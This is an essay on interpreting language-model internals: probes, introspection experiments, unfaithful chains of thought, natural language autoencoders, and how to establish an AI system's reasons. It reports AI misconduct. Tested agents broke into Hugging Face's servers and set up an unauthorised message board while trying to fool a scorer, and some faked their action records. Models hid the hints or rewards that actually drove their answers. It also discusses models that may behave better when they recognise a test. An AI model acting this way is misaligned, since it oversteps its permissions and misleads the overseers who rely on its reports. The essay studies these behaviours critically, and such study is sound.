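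A single direction can stand for something like a proposition, such as "E6 is mine" in the Othello network. The board's 64 squares, each with three possible states, need only 192 directions, but a language can express endlessly many propositions, so a network would need some way to build them from parts. Cao and colleagues also read the Othello board with a *tensor product* probe, which combines one set of numbers for the square with another for its state. A code like this could represent new combinations without a new direction for each, and an autoencoder that lists separate directions might miss how those combinations are built.

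Sparse autoencoders can also miss information that is known to be there. Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that theirs found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board, although linear probes read the board almost perfectly. Other autoencoders have done better, and Cao and colleagues could read the board from theirs. Still, failing to find a feature for a dangerous goal is poor evidence that the goal is absent.

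Even if an experiment identified the complete proposition that a state represents, it would not show whether the model believes the proposition, wants it to be true or only supposes it. For example, a model that controls a door might represent that the door is locked. To tell which attitude the model has, a researcher could give it this proposition as a fact, as a goal and as a supposition. If the model believes that the door is locked, it should look for a key when it needs to get through. If it wants the door locked and finds it open, it should lock the door. If it only supposes that the door is locked, it should work out what would follow but not act on the conclusion.

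The researcher could then look for an activation pattern that carries "the door is locked" in all three cases and another that differs between them. Moving only the second pattern from the goal case to the fact case should turn the belief into a goal about the same door. If only the first pattern is moved, the attitude should stay the same but be about something else. If this worked for many propositions, it would be much better evidence of attitudes than a probe that labels sentences "believed" or "wanted", since those labels might reflect only words such as "know" and "please".

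### Experiments that succeed for the wrong reason

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that information a probe finds but the network never uses may be "leftover" from earlier processing. The untrained Othello network is an extreme case. It had learned nothing about the game, but its random weights preserved enough information about the moves for probes to do better than always guessing "empty".

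Yanai Elazar and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 with a method they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. Then they measured how much worse the model did at its task. Because deleting almost anything from an activation can hurt performance, they compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. They concluded that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with the property's importance to the task, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports.

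Harding points out two ways that removing directions can still mislead. A more powerful probe may still find the property in what remains, so the network might be able to find it too. The deleted directions may also carry information about other properties. If removing information about which nouns are plural also damages information about the sentence's grammatical structure, the model may choose the wrong verb because it can no longer identify the subject. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties and checking that their predictions barely change. However, researchers cannot check every property, and some that matter may be ones no human has thought of.

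An intervention can produce the expected result through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of false positive in 2023, and a made-up activation with two numbers shows how it works. The first number is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, but setting it to 1 would make later layers produce a plural verb. The network normally computes the verb from information elsewhere.

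Suppose a researcher studies the direction (1, 1), which combines the two numbers equally. A probe along this direction perfectly distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. She then takes a singular sentence, with activation (−1, 0), and adds (1, 1) so that its position along this direction matches that of a plural sentence, with activation (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the network now chooses a plural verb. The probe and the intervention both succeed, even though the network never uses this direction to tell singular from plural.

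She might discover the problem by comparing the edited activation with real ones, since (0, 1) never occurs on a real input. But an unusual activation doesn't always count against an interpretation. Li and colleagues deliberately produced boards that no game could reach, and the network's success on those boards supported their interpretation. Their evidence is stronger than hers because each edit had to produce the right set of legal moves. An edit that works by an accidental route might still produce a plural verb, but it would be unlikely to produce the right moves in a thousand different Othello positions.

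Interventions can also fail even when a network uses the information. Harding mentions backup mechanisms that take over when someone edits a state, and edits that push an activation so far from its normal range that the network behaves strangely. So a failed intervention is weak evidence that a network doesn't use a state, especially in an early layer, where much of the processing is still to come.

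### Contents that vary together

Researchers have tested what an internal state represents by finding inputs or edits for which rival interpretations predict different results. In board-game experiments, they have distinguished "mine", which depends on whose turn it is, from "black", which doesn't, and the state of the board from the legal moves. They have also distinguished truth from a signal that reverses when a sentence contains "not". When two properties nearly always occur together in ordinary data, researchers can sometimes separate them by selecting or writing unusual examples. For instance, testing on a model that lies without being instructed to can distinguish a probe for lies from a probe for instructions to lie.

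Even unusual examples can't separate some other possible contents. The four readings of the Othello squares all predict the same legal moves, and a text-only model may never receive input that distinguishes Texas from the pattern of words about it. Harding suggests that when properties occur together in the training data, and researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

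Sometimes two possible contents of a state also differ in a way that no experimental result could settle. Suppose that every biography of a minor composer gives the same wrong year of birth, and a model learned the date from them. If a researcher finds the correct year in a baptism record and gives the model a sentence with the wrong one, a truth probe will probably classify the sentence as true. That is a mistake if the state represents what is true, but not if it represents what the texts agree on. She can edit the state so that the model gives the correct year, but this won't show which of the two the state represented.

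## A network's reports about its own states

Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for a composer, and a researcher can't tell whether it believes the date or only records what the biographies agree on. The researcher could ask the model. People often learn this sort of thing about each other by asking. If a friend says "I'm only telling you what's in the books", we learn something about her attitude that we might never have learned from her behaviour. A language model can write the same sentence, but it learned to write from texts in which people describe their thoughts, so it could give a convincing description whatever was happening inside it. Its answer is useful only if researchers can show that the answer depends on the state it describes.

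*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives four criteria for introspective awareness, three of which concern the report's accuracy and its causes. The report must be *accurate*. It must be *grounded*, meaning that the model would have given a different report if its state had been different. A model that says it is a transformer is accurate, but its report may not be grounded, because it may only have learned to say so. The state's influence on the report must also be *internal*, meaning that it doesn't depend on the model reading its own output. A model that reports that it keeps mentioning the sea fails this criterion if it worked that out from its last few sentences, as any other reader of the conversation could.

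Lastly, the model must register its state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate whatever makes a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It might write "I am thinking about", because that is a natural way to begin, and then "love", because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before finishing it. Lindsey says his experiments provide only indirect evidence on this criterion.

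### Inserting a concept

Lindsey obtained an activation pattern for a concept such as bread by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before using the word for that concept. The last requirement excluded responses in which the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

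With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Lindsey also inserted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was "no". The models didn't say "yes" more often, so the patterns were not simply making them agreeable.

In one failure, the model denied detecting anything after an insertion of "ocean", but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The pattern had affected what it wrote even though it did not report the pattern. Stronger insertions could overwhelm a model, making it talk about specks of dust as if it could see them.

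Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the nine released models Lindsey tested, but among the others, more capable models were not reliably better. Models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better overall than guessing. Some variants Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms.

In another experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text of the conversation.

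Lindsey had to know what each pattern stood for before he could score the reports. He called a pattern "bread" because he had made it from a request about bread. This is a third-person method, like the ones researchers use to name features. He also tried random patterns and reversed versions of the concept patterns. The model sometimes noticed these and named things such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", but he couldn't tell whether it was right because he had no other way to find out what the patterns meant. Even the "bread" pattern might have represented the food, the word, or a plan to talk about bread, and the answer "bread" would have counted as a success in all three cases.

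### Noticing without naming

Later experiments suggest that noticing an inserted concept and naming it are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an insertion in 53.9 per cent of its usable responses and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent. When nothing was inserted, Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50.

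About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 specific wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had a blurred view of the inserted concept, their wrong guesses should instead have been close to it, such as "toast" for "bread". The models seem to detect that something is wrong without being able to tell what it is, and to guess a common concept. The model named the right concept much less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the insertion before the answer began. This suggests that models often name the concept because the insertion is pushing them to talk about it.

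Even the reports of an insertion need controls. At one of the settings that worked well, Qwen also reported in 29 per cent of trials that it could feel it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent it affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its rate of reporting real insertions, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is genuine at those layers. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report that a thought had been injected into a different model as into itself.

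*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the circuit behind these reports in another open model, Gemma3-27B. Some components promote the answer "No" by default. Earlier components respond to insertions that disturb the activations in any of many directions, and they suppress the components that promote "No". The model names the concept using largely different components in later layers. This mechanistic evidence supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

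It also shows that a model's denial can be misleading. When the researchers removed a direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate for insertions rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an insertion, but the last layers reversed this increase. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen-32B can detect an insertion even when it occurs only in the first turn and has stopped by the time the model answers.

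It is still unclear what the models are detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's test, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. They therefore added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the original test, but they often described these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell these trials apart from real injections.

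Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because only Anthropic can change its activations. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models did better than chance at naming a concept he inserted while they read a sentence, and could still copy the sentence correctly. So they may separate insertions from text better than the open models do. But that task was different and did not include a prompt designed to produce the same disturbance.

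A model that passed the harder test might still not represent its own states. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation exceeds some threshold. The rule could be very reliable without representing the activation as altered, just as a smoke alarm doesn't represent its own battery as charged. They want evidence of a separate internal state that is about the activation. To establish that, researchers would again need a theory of content, this time for the monitoring state.

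They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words predicted the labels about as well as the models did, so success may not have required the models to examine their own activations. When the researchers chose labels that didn't match any meaningful property of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

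The best-supported reports are therefore reports that something is unusual. They show that a vehicle, here a pattern of activation, has changed, but they provide little information about its content.

### How a model says it adds

People usually ask a model for its reasons, which is a harder test than asking whether it notices a disturbance. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they carry out calculations. In the best-known example, from the study that included the Dallas experiment, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

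The schoolbook method is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and the model's training data contained many descriptions of it, but nothing suggests that the model used it. If it had learned a third way of adding, the model would presumably still have described the schoolbook method, so the report also fails Lindsey's requirement that reports be grounded.

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what a state does. A model's chain of thought often improves its answer, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on the written steps. Šekrst and Geld describe two ways to check. One is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or introduced mistakes into it, and found that the answer often stayed the same. The other is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen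 and colleagues looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

Both models are well behind current systems, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often newer ones leave out their reasons. But the problem still occurs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a case where Claude Opus 4.6 kept reaching 24 in its written calculations but kept answering 48, so anyone who read only the calculations would have predicted the wrong output.

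Written reasoning can still be informative. If a problem is too long for a model to solve without writing, the written steps are part of how it solves the problem, and changing one should change the answer. Written reasoning was also the best guide to hidden beliefs in Cooney's experiment, though the choice of beliefs favoured it.

### Stockings and faces

People also give false reasons without lying. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes that produce their judgements, and instead explain those judgements from general beliefs about why people do things. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. The model's account of addition is similar, because it describes the usual method instead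 of the one the model used.

Lederman and Mahowald read Nisbett and Wilson as saying that people do notice that something unusual has happened in their minds, and then invent an account of what it was. They see this as another similarity with Qwen, which may do the same when it correctly reports an insertion and then guesses "apple".

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues published experiments on *choice blindness* in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked people to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those other people gave for real choices. Lindsey's model made a comparable mistake when it accepted the word "bread" as its own, although the false evidence was about the model's earlier state rather than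 about a choice.

These studies don't show that people never know their own minds. Šekrst and Geld discuss a later brain–computer interface experiment, which found that people's reports about their choices drew on both internal evidence and what the researchers told them, and that misleading feedback had more effect when the internal evidence was weak. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished people's reports of what they had in mind during a task from their explanations of why they did something. A shopper may know that she was thinking about the texture of the stockings and still be wrong that it determined her choice.

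This distinction is also useful for language models. A model might reliably report that it is processing something about bread but be wrong about what that state does. To check, researchers need a record that doesn't come from the model's own report, just as Johansson and colleagues had a record of each choice that didn't come from the person who made it. Researchers can record every activation in a network, but they still have to interpret the record.

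### From activations to English and back

Anthropic has developed a method that produces a description of an activation in English without asking the model any questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a *natural language autoencoder*. It works like this:

1. Researchers take an activation from one layer of the model they want to study.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives the activation in the place where a word would normally go in a fixed prompt. It writes a few short passages of English about it.
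3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the English and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt activation comes closer to the original.

The measure of success is the share of variance that the method recovers:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

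If always guessing the mean gave an error of 100 and the rebuilt activations had an error of 30, the share of variance explained would be 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the English to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. This training brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned from the summaries.

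The researchers tested some of the descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model would normally end the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

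In another test, Opus 4.6 received a line of code indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and then a request for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizer described even numbers as "rewarded". The researchers changed this to "penalized", turned the change into activations in the same way, and got more odd numbers than when they added a random pattern. They say that the model's behaviour is fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public version of the model.

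### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not make the reconstruction worse. The score rewards a description for identifying the right activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does.

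A verbalizer could write "cheese" wherever the usual one would write "carrot", and vice versa. If the reconstructor had learned the same code, every rebuilt activation would be exactly as good as before. Success at the task therefore doesn't determine what the words mean, just as it doesn't determine which of the 112 readings is right for the network that adds modulo 113. Training discourages such codes because both copies learned their English from Claude's summaries and the penalty keeps them close to it. So the ordinary meanings of the words come from outside the activation.

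Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a code that ordinary readers could not follow. When they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the rebuilt activations were only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, though a code that consistently swapped two concepts would survive translation.

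The edits test the descriptions more directly. If "rabbit" in a description referred to something unrelated to the rhyme, changing it to "mouse" would be unlikely to make the model write about a mouse. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but say that the evidence comes from changing the model and watching what it does, not from the reconstruction score. They are right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who checked each of their case studies by some independent method, don't claim otherwise. The objection is decisive against treating a high score as proof that a description is faithful, but much weaker against using the descriptions to decide which experiments to run.

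The edit about rewards is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it reveals a belief about the situation, because the edited words mention only rewards and penalties, yet the edit changes which numbers the model chooses. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a particular output. A disposition seems the least likely of the three, since the edit doesn't mention odd numbers. Researchers could test between the other two with a prompt saying that someone falsely claimed even numbers earn a reward. The state might look the same as before if it only represents what the text mentions, but it should change if it is a belief about the reward.

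The descriptions also contain many plain mistakes. One named a particular Korean historical record when the text mentioned only Korean records in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in descriptions of neighbouring activations. Deleting true claims damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims, and Šekrst and Geld point out that this is expected if the score rewards closeness rather than truth. During training, the score improved while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

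All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the results don't extend to claims about what the model is thinking. They add that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

They still see two advantages over asking the model a question. A question can lead the model to work out an answer it hadn't considered before, and a deceptive model might lie, whereas the verbalizer's training rewards it for describing the activation fully. But even a full description could identify a state correctly and be wrong about its role. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers weren't lying when they gave wrong reasons for their choices. Although the verbalizer begins as a copy of the model, it is a second system interpreting a single list of numbers from the first, so its output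 is not the model's report on itself, even if it is written like one.

### What a model is ready to say

A model may fail to mention a state because training discourages it from doing so, or because there is no route from that state to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to find the states that have such a route. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers measure how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This shows which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it doesn't mention them in a given case. They call the tool the Jacobian lens and the resulting set of representations the J-space.

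The name "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that most processing in the brain is automatic and separate, but a small part becomes available to many systems at once, so that a person can report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can't observe her brain adjusting her posture but can describe the plan she is making to go shopping. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a language model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary grew out of several exchanges with Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

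If the division is real, it could explain why some self-reports are better than others. The two routes for adding 36 and 59 might lie outside the J-space, just as a person cannot observe the adjustment of their posture, while the answer 95 lies inside it. Researchers would then have reason to trust reports about some states more than others, and could test this with insertions inside and outside the J-space. But being able to report a state is not the same as being conscious of it, so the J-space would not by itself satisfy Searle's connection principle.

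The lens also labels a state with the words that the state tends to produce. These labels add evidence about how the model uses the state, but they don't settle whether a state that makes the model ready to say "Texas" represents the place or the word.

### Calibrating a report

Once a thermometer has been shown to agree with other measurements, it can be trusted to measure temperatures that nobody has measured another way. Self-reports could become useful in the same way. If a model named inserted concepts correctly across thousands of varied cases, with no false alarms, its reports would be some evidence about states that nobody had labelled. The models in these experiments are far from that reliable. They also did best on insertions, which never happen in normal use, and a model that can report "bread" may not be able to report a goal. Researchers usually have no independent record of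 a model's hidden goals, or of its suspicion that it is being tested, to calibrate its reports against.

Calibrating a model's reports also gives them the limits of the labels used in training. If researchers can't tell whether a pattern represents Texas or the word "Texas", they can't reward a model for reporting the correct one. They could train it to say "I am thinking about the place and not the word", but they wouldn't know whether the report was accurate.

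Even a perfectly accurate report would need interpreting. Suppose the network that adds modulo 113 could report "I am adding 3 and 5". If we read every token as standing for twice as much, the same words mean that it is adding 6 and 10, which is also true on that reading, so the report fits whichever reading we had already chosen.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words refer to what people use them to refer to, the word "Texas" in the report refers to the place. The report's meaning is then clear, but the report could still be false. A model could call its state a thought about Texas when it isn't one, just as the model said it had carried the 1 when it hadn't.

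Self-reports can still suggest possibilities that researchers hadn't considered. Suppose the self-report is that the model doesn't believe the composer's birth year and is only repeating the biographies. The researcher can test this, without mentioning the biographies, by asking the model to work out how old the composer was when he wrote his first opera. If the model relies on the year without reservation, she has a reason to doubt the self-report.

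## Reading reasons and intentions in deployed systems

People most want to know a system's reasons when it has done something harmful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One explanation is that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat. That is a cause of the attack but not the agents' reason for it, just as a bad night's sleep might cause someone to shout at a colleague without being their reason for shouting. Another explanation is that the agents wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. That is a *reason*, something that made the attack worth carrying out from the agents' point of view.

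### Reasons as causes

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson analysed a reason for an action as a desire to do something of a certain kind, together with a belief that the action is of that kind. Such a desire and belief make the action intelligible, but a person can have both and still act for some other reason. Suppose a pianist has a concert next week and also enjoys annoying her neighbour, who hates the piano. Either fact would make sense of her practising. If she is practising only for the concert, Davidson would say that her desire to play well caused her to practise and her desire to annoy him did not.

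Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons were causes. One of their arguments was that causes need laws, and there is no law by which people with a given desire and belief always act on them. Davidson replied that we can know a stone broke a window without being able to state a law that covers the case.

If Davidson is right, a researcher who wants to establish an AI system's reason for doing something has to show that the system had states with the right contents and that these states caused what it did. A plausible explanation isn't enough, even when the system wrote it, because models sometimes follow a hint in the prompt and then give a different reason for their answer. An intervention can help test whether a state was the cause. If a pianist has two desires that could each lead her to practise, one of them to prepare for a concert, and she stops when the concert is cancelled,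 she was probably practising for the concert. If she carries on, the result is harder to interpret, because her other desire may have taken over. Similarly, networks often have backup routes to the same output, so removing a state may change nothing even if that state was the reason.

### The climber's grip

Davidson later saw that being caused by a desire and belief isn't enough to make an action intentional. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly how attitudes must cause an action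 for it to be intentional.

Something similar could easily happen in a language model. Suppose a coding agent is tidying some files and represents that deleting a certain log would hide a mistake it made. This representation makes the word "delete" more likely in whatever the agent writes next, and it types "delete" in a command when it had planned to archive the log. If a researcher suppresses this representation, the log survives, so the representation did cause the deletion. But the deletion was more like a slip of the tongue than a cover-up. The pattern for "ocean" that Lindsey inserted into a model affected the model's wording in much the same way.

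This is a problem for Chalmers's proposed log of reasons, which records a link if the earlier attitude played a substantial role. The climber's desire played a substantial role in his letting go, so a log that applied the same test to actions would list the desire as his reason.

A researcher could learn more by checking whether the action changes when something else would serve the goal better. She could tell the agent that renaming the log would hide the mistake and that deleting it would set off an alert. The agent should switch to renaming if it is trying to hide the mistake, but keep deleting if the word "delete" is merely making delete commands more likely. This test would expose the kind of deviant chain that seems most likely in a language model, though it doesn't give a general definition of acting for a reason. Philosophers have found counterexamples with deviant chains for many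 proposed definitions.

### One act under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe described a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank, poisoning the people in the house and casting a shadow on the rocks behind him. These are all descriptions of one act, but he may intend it under only some of them. Anscombe's test is whether we can ask him "Why are you doing that?" and get a reason. If he answers "I didn't know I was", the act wasn't intentional under that description. Someone who doesn't know about the poison can intentionally fill the tank without intentionally poisoning anyone.

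Anscombe did not think that reasons were causes, but her point about descriptions holds either way. A mechanistic account must therefore show which effects of an action the system represented and which of those it was aiming at. One sign of an aim is that the system tries again when it fails. A poisoner whose poison doesn't work will probably look for another, but he won't move a lamp to bring back his shadow if it disappears. A researcher can test for this sign by blocking one effect of an agent's action and seeing whether the agent finds another way to produce it.

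### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer rather than by stealing answers. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. They had over 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, as well as records of about 1,300 runs, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

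Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Agents soon worked out how to produce the string without doing the task. But they concluded from a paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way, so they wanted to know how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI did not actually run this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the string.

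METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each one with every motive it expressed. METR's AI agents tagged 97 for interest in the scorer, 89 for interest in solutions or in records of other runs, 25 for following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 for helping other agents. They also picked a main motive for each, which was interest in the scorer for about 60 per cent and interest in solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

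At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common tags, so most of them were like the pianist with two reasons to practise. The tags show which reasons the agents expressed, but not which reasons caused the attack. METR says that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and were hoping to find something useful. For some of them, there may be no fact about which motive was the main one.

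The investigators also report broader limits on their evidence. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and found it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked actions, although all the fakes METR found were small tests. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so the investigators could not rerun it under different conditions. Their evidence was text, and they report no measurements of the model's activations.

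Some evidence is better than the tags. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a solution. One important coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in its test. When other agents looked and found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if that hope was its reason for attacking, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

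The agents' reasoning also seems fairly candid. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. METR doesn't know why. Candid reasoning can still leave out a motive, but it is less likely to be a cover story.

A reader commenting on one investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do so. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding. Anscombe's man moves his arm to work the pump and works the pump to fill the tank, and an agent could likewise study the scorer in order to pass. The two explanations predict different behavior once an agent can no longer pass. METR found agents that risked failing their own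 tasks to get information for the other agents, which suggests that passing wasn't all they wanted. But some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it judged the risk to its own score too high.

| Rival reasons | What would separate them | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the scorer worked, or finding solutions | Whether agents choose the scorer's code or a set of solutions when they can have only one | No, though many agents thought their tasks had no solution |
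| Passing their own tasks, or helping the group | Whether agents still join when they have nothing to gain and something to lose | In part: some took risks for the group, but some of those thought they had nothing left to lose |
| Pursuing an aim of their own, or doing what other agents asked | Whether agents attack when they have the same information but receive no requests | No, because the investigators could not run the main model again |
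| Wanting to pass, or wanting to fail while having every belief about what leads to a pass reversed | Nothing: **same behaviour everywhere** | No observation could help |

For the last pair, the principle of charity favours the first reading, as it did for the chess program that moves its queen. The third pair matters more in practice. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of them may have treated requests on the board as instructions. METR's evidence strongly suggests that interest in the scorer was widespread, but it is weaker evidence that this interest, rather than another motive, led most of the agents to attack.

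### "It believes it is being tested"

Developers worry that a model might recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this in Claude models with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English. As Šekrst and Geld explain, the researchers could not observe directly whether a model believed it was in a test, so they changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. They did this in three ways:

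- They compared records of tests with records of ordinary use.
- They steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of a test.
- They edited test prompts to make them more realistic.

Each time, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more or less often, as expected, even when the model's output never mentioned it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But they argue that a state that represented how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is laid out like a benchmark, would respond the same way. This is a serious problem for the edited prompts, because making a prompt more realistic also makes it look less artificial. Steering doesn't solve the problem, because researchers still need a reason to think the direction they add represents awareness of a test rather than artificiality.

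Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used the usual method of training a linear probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests, here on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Another model then rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic style had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not tone.

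Devbunova also used casual prompts from a test dataset, and the usual probe classified none of them as tests. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of layout and purpose, classified all of these casual prompts as tests, but only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests. Devbunova concludes that the usual probes mostly detect layout, but that a probe can learn to detect context if the training data separate it from layout.

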